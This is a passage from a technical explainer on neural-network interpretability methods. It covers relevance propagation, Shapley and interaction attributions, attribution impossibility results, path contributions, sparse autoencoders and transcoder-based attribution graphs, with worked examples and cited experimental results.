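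This small tree is a good explanation by the standard used so far, because it makes correct predictions about inputs nobody has tried. It gives 4.11 at x = 2, close to the true square, and 11.05 at x = 4, far below 16. The tree shows that the network's error will grow as x moves further outside its training range. Aytekin also points out that the boundaries between the leaves aren't symmetrical around zero, so the network has not learned that x and −x have the same square.

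The same method is impractical for a large network. Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 units already gives at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. Pruning would remove many of them, but *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023), which formally proves the equivalence with trees, names finding and storing all the regions as a challenge. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, showed that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so the network can be a far more compact description than the written-out tree.

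For most current language models, the tree isn't even finite. They use smooth activation functions such as Swish, so a neuron's gate can take any value between its extremes, and Aytekin acknowledges that a single such neuron makes the tree infinitely wide. Attention weights and σ also vary continuously, so the detached Jacobian holds only at a point, whereas Chu and colleagues' maps hold across regions.

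### Using frozen maps to guess at interventions

A frozen map can still be useful as a source of guesses rather than as the explanation. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which predates transformers, passes an output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the parts of each layer so that the total stays the same. Its rules for transformers involve nearly the same freezing as Golden's method.

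Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used these rules to estimate the results of activation patching, which is slow because each patch requires its own run. A faster method, attribution patching, multiplies the change in a part's activation by the ordinary gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to that activation. RelP replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from relevance propagation:

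estimated effect = (patched activation − original activation) · ρ

It needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score every part of the model. The table compares its rules with Golden's choices for a Llama model.

| Step | Form | Golden | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / σ | Freeze σ | Freeze σ |
| Attention | weights × values | Freeze the weights | Freeze the weights |
| Gated MLP | Swish(g) × u | Freeze Swish(g) | Freeze the sigmoid inside Swish, then give half the credit to each factor |

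The half rule in the last row prevents double counting. Suppose the two factors are 2 and 5, so the output is 10. The gradient with respect to the first factor is 5, and multiplying it by the factor's value gives 10. The second factor also gets 10, for a total of 20. Halving both scores brings the total back to 10. Golden's choice also conserves the total, but gives 0 to the first factor and 10 to the second. In the real model, setting either factor to zero would remove the full 10, so under each rule at least one score mispredicts the effect of removing its factor.

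A map with the wrong slope can predict interventions better than the true gradient, because patching often makes large changes and the gradient is only reliable for small ones. For example, RMSNorm acting on a single number divides it by its own size, so 3 becomes 1 and −3 becomes −1. At 3 the gradient is zero, because small changes don't affect the output, so it predicts that switching to −3 will have no effect. If we freeze the divisor σ at 3, the map is x/3, which correctly gives −1. Freezing can also do worse than the gradient. If 3 changes to 6 instead, the output stays at 1, as the gradient predicts, but the frozen map gives 2.

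Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore compared both estimates with real patching. They used 100 pairs of prompts from the "Mary and John" task, with the names swapped within each pair, and eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did much better on the residual stream. These correlations show that RelP gets the relative sizes of the effects about right. They don't show that the sizes themselves are right, because the correlation would still be perfect if every estimate were half the true effect, as with the slope of 3x.

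The gains were smaller for attention outputs. RelP holds the attention pattern fixed, so it misses any effect a part has only by changing where later heads attend. Some heads direct the name movers to "Mary" in this way. Attribution graphs, which trace influence between learned features, also freeze attention. Researchers using RelP have to choose suitable rules for each architecture, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it only on fairly simple tasks where the answer is a single token.

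Arora and colleagues used RelP to choose the neurons for their small verb-agreement circuits. They computed the scores with the nonlinear steps frozen, but tested the circuits in the original model, where σ, the gates and the attention weights could change in response to the ablation. In a fully frozen model, removing any one part has exactly the effect its score predicts, so testing the scores there would have shown nothing about the original model.

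## Sharing out the output when parts interact

RelP and Golden's method divide the product 2 × 5 differently between its factors, and nothing in the model determines which split is right. Any rule that gives each factor a single share has to divide a product that neither factor produces alone.

We can avoid this by adding terms for combinations of parts. The resulting sum correctly predicts the effect of every removal, but it can have an enormous number of terms. Most of the methods below are meant to shorten it.

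### A term for every combination

Choose n parts of a model and a baseline value for each, such as zero or an average. Let v(S) be the output when the parts in the set S keep their normal values and all the others are at their baselines. For two parts, A and B, the joint term is whatever their separate effects leave over:

I(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

For a larger set S, we subtract the terms of all its smaller subsets in the same way. With |S| for the number of parts in S, this gives

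I(S) = sum of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × v(T) over all subsets T of S

These terms are known as Möbius coefficients or Harsanyi dividends.

In the earlier three-part model, A writes 3, B writes minus whatever A wrote, and C writes 2. With zero as the baseline, the only nonzero terms are 3 for A, 2 for C, and −3 for A and B together. To forecast the output after a removal, we drop every term that involves the removed part and add the rest. This gives 2 without A and 3 + 2 = 5 without B. Both forecasts are correct, as are those for removing C alone or A and B together, whereas each list of single shares gave a wrong forecast for one removal.

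This works for any model. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) explains that the terms reproduce the output exactly for all 2ⁿ combinations of present and missing parts. But we need all 2ⁿ outputs to compute the 2ⁿ terms, so the expansion is only the full table of experimental results written in another form. Ten parts give 1,024 terms, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small give about 2 × 10⁴³.

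The expansion also describes only the effects of removing parts. The −3 would be the same if B wrote nothing and A wrote 3 only when B was missing, and we can't use any of the terms to predict what happens if we set A's output to 7.

### Dividing up the joint terms

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, turns the expansion back into one share per part. It divides each joint term equally among its members:

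shareᵢ = sum of I(S) / |S| over all sets S that contain part i

In the three-part model, we assign half of the −3 to each of A and B, so the shares are 1.5 for A, −1.5 for B and 2 for C. We get the same numbers by starting with every part at its baseline, restoring the parts one at a time, and averaging the change each part makes over all possible orders.

The rule distributes every term in full, so the shares always add up to the difference between the normal output and the output with every part at its baseline. Researchers call this completeness.

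Integrated gradients, a popular method for attributing an output to the model's inputs, is also complete. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to its real value x, and credits each small change in the output to the inputs that caused it:

shareⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × (average slope of the output with respect to xⱼ along the line)

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients, the Shapley value and RelP's half rule all split the product 2 × 5 equally, giving each factor 5. For integrated gradients, the slope with respect to the first factor rises from 0 to 5 along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Its average is 2.5, so the first factor's share is 2 × 2.5 = 5.

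### The same shares for AND and OR

Two simple models show what a complete list of shares can leave out. One computes the AND of two inputs, and the other computes the OR. Both inputs are on, so each model outputs 1.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither, one or both inputs on | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Term for each input alone | 0 | 1 |
| Term for the pair | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley share of each input | ½ | ½ |
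| Fall in output when one input is switched off and the other stays on | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in output when one input is switched on and the other stays off | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley shares are identical, but removing one input eliminates the output under AND and leaves it unchanged under OR. Each share is the average of the two experimental results in the last two rows and equals neither of them. Integrated gradients also gives each input ½ for smooth versions of the two functions, ab for AND and a + b − ab for OR.

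These shares can't show whether a model depends on an input. The subset terms do distinguish AND from OR, since the pair's term is positive for AND and negative for OR.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about small changes to an input. It covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is linear here if, whenever the model's output is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's share depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

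The idea is easy to see with one input, whose current value is 1 and whose baseline is 0. Completeness forces its share to be f(1) − f(0). The share is therefore 0 for all three of these functions:

- |2x − 1|, which rises as x increases past 1
- 1 − |2x − 1|, which falls
- a constant, which doesn't change

The share depends on the output at a distant baseline, but the question is about the model's behaviour near 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can combine any behaviour near the current input with any share, because its output further away can be adjusted to produce that share. So no test based only on the attribution can be guaranteed to do better than guessing, meaning its true positive rate may be no higher than its false positive rate.

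The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood being studied, which it almost always does. The class of models must also include functions that bend in this way, as the class of moderately large ReLU networks does. The theorem is a worst-case result over that class, so it doesn't prove that the attributions of any particular trained network are useless.

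Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten trained networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

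Several options remain. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and an ordinary gradient correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes. Another option is to run the model on many altered inputs. In one of the paper's examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The check never gives a false alarm and detects over 90% of sensitive models, as long as the output never changes faster than the input. The theorem also doesn't rule out the full subset expansion, because the expansion isn't limited to one number per part.

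*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a related proof, checked in Lean, that when features are collinear (they carry overlapping information), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### One head measured in two backgrounds

The last two rows of the AND/OR table correspond to the two directions of activation patching. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare them for attention heads. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the gain from putting a head's clean value into a corrupted run. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the loss from putting its corrupted value into a clean run. The difference is an interaction term:

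INT = NIE − PIE

INT is the pair term from the subset expansion, where one part is the head and the other is everything that bypasses it. It is +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

The paper proves that INT equals the product of the change in the head's output, the average curvature of the later computation, and the change in everything else. INT is zero if the later computation is linear over the relevant range, and tends to be small if the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. This may explain why some earlier work found little interaction. On subject-verb agreement, where only one word changes between singular and plural, the two effects gave almost the same ranking of GPT-2 small's heads (correlation 0.996). On the "Mary and John" task, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.51. In GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15.

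Head 9.9, one of the name movers, has a PIE of 2.58, the largest of any head in GPT-2 small. Its INT is −2.28, so its NIE is only 0.29, which ranks twelfth. An experimenter who restores heads to a corrupted run would start with head 9.9, while one who removes heads from a clean run might overlook it.

Ranking by PIE misses other heads. Nine earlier heads help to detect the repeated name and pass on its position. All nine rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one does by PIE. A corrupted prompt with three different names has no repeated name to detect, so restoring one of these heads by itself has very little effect.

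Groups of heads interact too. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the margin between the two names fell by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than replacing the circuit alone. The other heads push towards the correct name when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong name when its outputs are replaced, so neither effect alone describes their role.

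INT can help us decide what to look for, but it combines a head's interactions with all the rest of the model. For example, INT is positive both for the heads that detect the repeated name and for those that suppress the copied name, yet the two groups interact in opposite ways with the heads that steer the name movers' attention. Removing a steering head makes the detectors less useful and the suppressors less harmful. A negative INT doesn't identify a backup either, since three of the four backup heads most like name movers had almost no interaction with the name movers as a group.

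Benchmarks can also make interactions look rarer than they are. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from short programs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs. A method that ignores interactions could do well on these programs and still fail on a trained language model.

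### Pair scores and the three-way XOR

Measuring how parts interact in pairs may still not be enough. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) studies the XOR of three random bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Missing bits are replaced with coin flips, so if even one is missing, the expected output is ½ whatever the others are. Every term for a single bit or a pair is therefore zero, and the only effect, +½ or −½, belongs to all three bits together.

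Their theorem covers several existing ways of scoring pairs. Some, including the Shapley-Taylor index, separate effects by how many inputs they involve. When these methods also allow terms for triples, which is the case the proof covers, they give every pair a score of 0. The Shapley interaction index instead spreads the three-way effect over the pairs, giving each pair +¼ or −¼ depending on whether the output is 1 or 0. Users commonly read a positive score as cooperation and a negative one as redundancy, so they would describe the same function in opposite ways on different inputs.

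Aghilar and colleagues conclude that one number per pair isn't enough to distinguish unique, redundant and synergistic effects. They restrict the theorem to functions like this one, where all the interaction involves at least three parts. The problem here is stopping at pairs, because a report that included the triple's term would show the effect clearly.

Their alternative gives each part three numbers. They measure how much adding the part reduces the model's error, starting from every possible combination of the other parts, and then define

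unique = smallest gain

redundant = gain on its own − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − gain on its own

These add up to the largest gain. In the three-way XOR, each bit has a synergistic effect of ½ and no unique or redundant effect. The split also distinguishes the two models in the earlier table. If we count gains in output instead of reductions in error, each input has a synergistic effect of 1 under AND and a redundant effect of 1 under OR.

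Aghilar and colleagues tried this on ten heads from the "Mary and John" circuit, running all 1,024 combinations with mean ablation. Name mover 10.0 had a gain of −0.24 on its own but a synergistic effect of 1.02. In pairs, the head that detects repeated patterns was strongly synergistic with the heads that steer the name movers, and redundant with a head that detects duplicate names. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which the steering heads rely on information from the detectors.

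However, the three numbers are extremes, so a single unusual combination of heads can determine one of them. A head's synergy score also doesn't show which other heads it interacts with. The ten heads included none of the documented backups, which would have tested the redundancy score more rigorously.

### Contributions of whole paths

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide the output among paths. A path is a chain of units, one from each layer, running from an input to the output. By the chain rule, each slope in integrated gradients is the sum, over all paths from that input, of the product of the slopes along each path's links. A path's contribution is its product, averaged along the line from the baseline, times the change in the input. The contributions of all the paths through a neuron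 add up to the neuron's contribution, and those of all paths add up to the change in output.

Their toy network computes a + b − ab, a smooth version of OR. Each input affects the output both directly and through the product ab. When a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 1.

| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| a, direct | 1 |
| a, through the product | −1 |
| b, direct | 2 |
| b, through the product | −1 |

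The two paths from a cancel, so a's total contribution is 0. Reporting only this total would make a look irrelevant, whereas the paths show two strong effects in opposite directions. But the path contributions still don't predict the effect of removing a. Dropping a's two paths from the sum leaves the output at 1, while setting a to zero raises it to 2. The product contributes −2 when both inputs are present, and each path through it is assigned half, as under the Shapley value. Dropping a's paths therefore removes only half of the product's contribution, while setting a to zero removes all of it.

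The same kind of cancellation occurs in a trained network. Liu and colleagues examined a neuron in a small digit classifier that was active on images of 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3, because large positive and negative contributions along its 16,384 paths to that score nearly cancelled. They then patched all of the neuron's positive paths, all of its negative paths, or both, for every combination of digit and output score. The results closely matched the summed contributions, which is good evidence that the method can predict the effects of interventions on large groups of paths, at least for this neuron.

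Listing the paths is a bigger problem. In a three-layer digit classifier with about 1.6 billion paths, less than 0.1% accounted for half the output, but that could still mean more than a million paths. Liu and colleagues devised a search that finds the strongest paths without listing the rest. On a laptop, it found the top 100,000 of about 10²⁸ paths in a 12-layer network in 11 minutes. Applying it to single neurons in GPT-2 small would be much harder, because one table of slopes between two layers would take 2.5 terabytes.

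They also looked at pairs of attention heads in an image classifier and found recurring patterns of positive and negative contributions, some of which changed sign from image to image. They make no claim about what these patterns mean.

### Whether a few terms are enough

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University keeps the subset expansion and argues that nearly all of its terms are negligible. The parts are usually words or regions of an image. A term for three words represents an AND relationship, because masking any one of the words removes it. If only a few dozen terms matter, they are enough to predict the output for every combination of masked words.

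Ren and colleagues tested three language models with up to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words from each sentence. They counted a term as salient if it was larger than 5% of the largest one. On average, about 29 to 51 of the 1,024 terms were salient, depending on the model. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) reported similar sparsity in image classifiers and language models, with little change as the models got larger.

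Ren and colleagues also proved that the number of salient terms is limited if the model has no interactions above a certain size, is on average more confident when fewer words are masked, and doesn't lose confidence too steeply as more words are masked. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition, and the others also had fairly few salient terms.

The proof explains only part of the sparsity seen in the experiments. Its upper bound on the number of terms averaged between 184 and 293, several times the number found. Ren and colleagues computed this bound with the maximum size of an interaction set to nine words, which excludes only one of the 1,024 terms for a ten-word input.

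Sparsity also depends on how we remove parts. Consider the three-way XOR with all three bits equal to 1. If we replace missing bits with coin flips, the only joint term is ½, for all three bits together. If we set missing bits to 0, each bit has a term of 1, each pair has −2, and the triple has 4. These seven terms add up to the correct output, 1, but none of them is negligible. Ren and colleagues list parity tasks like this one among the cases where interactions aren't sparse, along with noisy outputs and OR relationships among many inputs.

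Writing an OR of ten inputs with AND terms takes one term for each of the 1,023 nonempty subsets. The group therefore added OR terms, so that one term can replace all 1,023. This is a sensible way to shorten the description, but it means the sparsity comes partly from the choice of terms. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), an earlier paper from the group, describes separating out OR interactions as a trick for making the results sparser.

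The same paper acknowledges that no theory guarantees that a salient set of inputs represents a meaningful concept. A short list of terms can still help forecast the model's output when someone masks words in one sentence, but computing the list requires first running the model on all the masked versions of that sentence. The list also doesn't describe the model's internal workings. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) notes that a network can have an AND term for a set of inputs even if no neuron computes that AND.

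## Learned features with an error term that makes the sum exact

Interaction terms describe how the parts of a model combine, but someone still has to choose the parts. Heads and neurons come with the model, and many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a new set of parts, called features, from the model's activations. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a single concept, even one that the model spreads over many neurons. Learned features reproduce an activation only approximately, so researchers add the remainder back as an error term, which would make the sum exact for any set of features.

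### Rebuilding an activation from a dictionary

An SAE is a small network that takes in an activation x from one place in a model and tries to output the same x. Its encoder computes a strength z for every feature, its decoder holds a direction d for every feature, and the output is

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

where b is a constant vector. The set of directions is known as a dictionary, and it usually has far more entries than x has coordinates. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations with 2,304 coordinates. Training favours a small squared error but also keeps most strengths at zero, so that perhaps a hundred features are active on a given token. Without this second requirement the task would be trivial, because any 2,304 independent directions can rebuild every activation perfectly.

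The error term is whatever the SAE misses, e = x − x̂. Adding it back gives

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b + e

The sum is exact for any dictionary because of how e is defined. Suppose x is (3, 1), b is zero and each dictionary has at most one direction.

| Dictionary | Rebuilt activation | Error term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction (0.96, 0.28) | (3.03, 0.88) | (−0.03, 0.12) | (3, 1) |
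| Random direction (0.6, 0.8) | (1.56, 2.08) | (1.44, −1.08) | (3, 1) |
| No directions | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

In the last row, the error term is the entire activation, yet the sum is as exact as in the first row. The rows differ in the size of the error, so a small error achieved with few active features is better evidence for a dictionary than exactness is.

### What the error term contains

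Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the error is much more regular than random noise, which could be left unexplained with little harm. They studied SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and used a linear map to predict each error from the original activation. Depending on the SAE, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector. Predicting only the error's squared length worked better, typically explaining 70% to 95% of the variance. Larger SAEs also mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

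Engels and colleagues then separated the linearly predictable part of the error from the rest. As the SAEs grew, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers they examined, provided the number of active features stayed fixed. If this trend continues, enlarging this type of dictionary will never remove it. They suspect that the predictable part includes features the SAE has not yet learned, while the unpredictable part may not be a sparse sum of directions. Separate SAEs trained on the two parts left 54% of the variance unexplained for the predictable part and 59% for the unpredictable part. This difference fits their hypothesis but is too small to settle it. Adding either part back to the rebuilt activation recovered lost accuracy roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both affect the model's output.

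Engels and colleagues also describe Wes Gurnee's finding that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction damaged the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size. In follow-up work, other researchers used random changes that pointed along the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. SAE errors may therefore not be unusually harmful for their size. But the comparison suggests that they lie along directions the model is sensitive to, so an account that leaves them unexplained could miss something important.

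### Building an attribution graph

An SAE splits an activation at one point in the network into features. It doesn't show how features at one point lead to features at another, because the MLPs in between are nonlinear. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so the transcoder's features can stand in for the MLP's neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which trace a model's answer back through features to the words of the prompt.

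Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. For layer k,

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ

Here xₖ is the stream, Eₖ is the encoder and aₖ lists the feature activations. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Each D is a decoder that turns one layer's features into a contribution to ŷₖ, the rebuilt MLP output. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

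Ameisen and colleagues first replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the transcoder and ran the resulting model without corrections. Its top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. To avoid easy cases, they had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The test is also demanding because a mistake in an early layer affects every later layer.

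They then built a "local replacement model" for each prompt they studied. It freezes the attention patterns and normalisation scales, as Golden's method does. At every layer and token position, it also adds a constant equal to the real MLP output minus the rebuilt one. Every activation and logit then matches the original exactly. This raises agreement from 50% to 100% on prompts like those in the test, but it doesn't make any feature more accurate.

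The graph for a prompt has a node for each active feature, each token embedding, each error term and each likely output. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge = activation of s × weight from s to t

where the weight measures how strongly the directions s writes, carried forward by the stream and the frozen attention, match the direction t reads. For an error or an embedding, the vector itself takes the place of the activation and its directions. The edges into a feature add up to the feature's input before the threshold, so the graph is an exact decomposition at every feature as well as at the output. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path that leads back to one stops there.

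The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, and group similar features by hand.

### Influence that starts in the errors

To measure how much a graph leaves unexplained, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. They then follow all the paths backwards from the output. In one example graph, 61% of the influence came from the prompt tokens and the other 39% from error terms. The same graph scored 80% on a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for direct inputs to important nodes that come from something other than an error term.

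Another graph for the same prompt used ordinary transcoders, which each write to a single layer. Only 37% of the influence in that graph came from the prompt. Both graphs add up exactly, so their sums don't show that one traces much more of the computation than the other.

The two kinds of transcoder can also show different steps for the same prompt. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole path with features in layer 1. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, it would misdescribe the original model if that model does use the longer chain.

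In some cases the error terms hide nearly all of the relevant computation. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace what activated them. Frozen attention can also hide the important step. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features on the correct option but did not show how the model worked out that 1945 was correct.

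### Perturbing the original model

Ameisen and colleagues do not treat the exact match as evidence that the two models work the same way. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how well the two models agree when perturbed, and they measured it in several ways.

One experiment ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graphs was 0.72. The graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, but a rank correlation doesn't test whether the graphs get the sizes of those effects right.

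In a broader experiment, the researchers made the same perturbation in the original model and the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in the residual stream. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. After several more layers, their directions agreed much less and their sizes could differ greatly, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation scales cause the differences in size. The two models agree perfectly by construction when nothing is perturbed, so the cosine similarity of 0.8 is the first evidence of whether they share a mechanism.

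Some tests also succeed almost automatically. To change a feature, the researchers alter its contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of layers and hold those outputs fixed. Its direct effect on a feature within or just after that range is then nearly the same product of weights they used to compute the edge. Ameisen and colleagues write that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed" by such experiments. If A excites B and B excites C in the graph, changing A is almost guaranteed to have the predicted effect on B, so the experiment mainly tests the effect on C.

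In their case studies, they often had to set features to a negative multiple of their normal value to change the output, and they usually reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These results show that a feature can push the model in a certain direction, but they are weaker evidence of how much the feature contributes in a normal run.

### Replacing Texas with California

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found two routes to this answer in the attribution graph. One is a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In the other, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

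They tested the longer route on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged, and made the model name a different state's capital. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something that wasn't a capital.

The most informative experiment used a second prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Its graph had features for California where the first had features for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

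This is much stronger evidence than the exact sum. If the model represents a state at an intermediate step and then looks up its capital, changing that state to California should make the model answer "Sacramento", and it did. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before running the intervention. They didn't alter the error terms, so the new answer came from the features they changed. They also measured the model's actual output, which Lindsey and colleagues regard as the most important kind of validation because it doesn't depend on which layers they hold fixed.

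The experiment shows that the model can use an intermediate representation of the state to choose a capital, but it provides less support for the dictionary. Ordinary activation patching from the Oakland prompt, which uses no learned features, might also have produced "Sacramento", although it would probably have replaced other information too. Arora and colleagues found a "Texas" group among the raw neurons of a Llama model, and suppressing it also made the model name a different state's capital. So the intermediate step seems to be real, but there may be several good ways to divide it into parts.

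It is also one of the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an SAE's, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together for each activation, with some directions appearing far more often than others. They then trained four leading types of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

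All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 43%. Methods that reconstruct equally well can therefore differ widely in how many true features they find. The test is simplified because the artificial features occur independently, while real ones are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make the task harder.

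They also compared ordinary SAEs on real activations with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. The table gives results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 features active per token.

| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy at detecting a concept with one feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
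| Decoder directions kept close to random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test measures whether swapping feature strengths between words changes the intended fact without changing others. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the language spoken in Paris. The SAE with nearly random directions did as well as the fully trained one. The features of the partly random SAEs were also almost as easy to describe. When a language model used the descriptions to predict where features would be active, the scores were 0.87 for the partly random SAEs and 0.90 for the trained ones.

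These results count against the benchmarks, because an SAE can evidently pass them without learning its directions freely. But they don't show that a random dictionary is as good as a learned one. In the version that matched full training on causal editing, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction could still move far enough to have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn. When the directions were completely fixed, the causal editing score fell from 0.72 to 0.55.

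The benchmark may also not be sensitive enough to distinguish the versions. At layer 19 of the same model, every version, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than as a case against using them, and the results support that narrower conclusion.

### Whether the same features come back

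If a dictionary describes the model, a second dictionary for the same activations should contain roughly the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens when the amount of training data changes. It compares SAEs trained on between 5 million and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, once by the similarity of their encoder directions and once by the similarity of their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. These results are for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B.

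| Training tokens | Features with the same partner under both methods | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features were shared. Agreement is higher under the looser measure, but features with consistent partners can still differ from them in meaning. In one moderately similar pair from another SAE, the feature in the smaller run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

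Part of the problem is that training often stops too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, SAEs for a small transformer that does modular arithmetic stopped improving at reconstruction by epoch 20, but dictionaries from different random seeds kept growing more alike for over 1,000 epochs. Their average similarity eventually reached 0.73, about 2.4 times the level for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can look finished while the similarity is still within 1.5% of the random level.

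Some of the disagreement may also be fairly harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared SAEs across seeds, models and layers. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns. But these unstable features were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear from seed to seed. They seem to be different axes for the same subspaces, the same ambiguity that arises when we rotate coordinates. An analyst who relies on one unstable feature is therefore relying partly on the random seed, even if the subspace it belongs to is a stable property of the model.

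### The case for learned features

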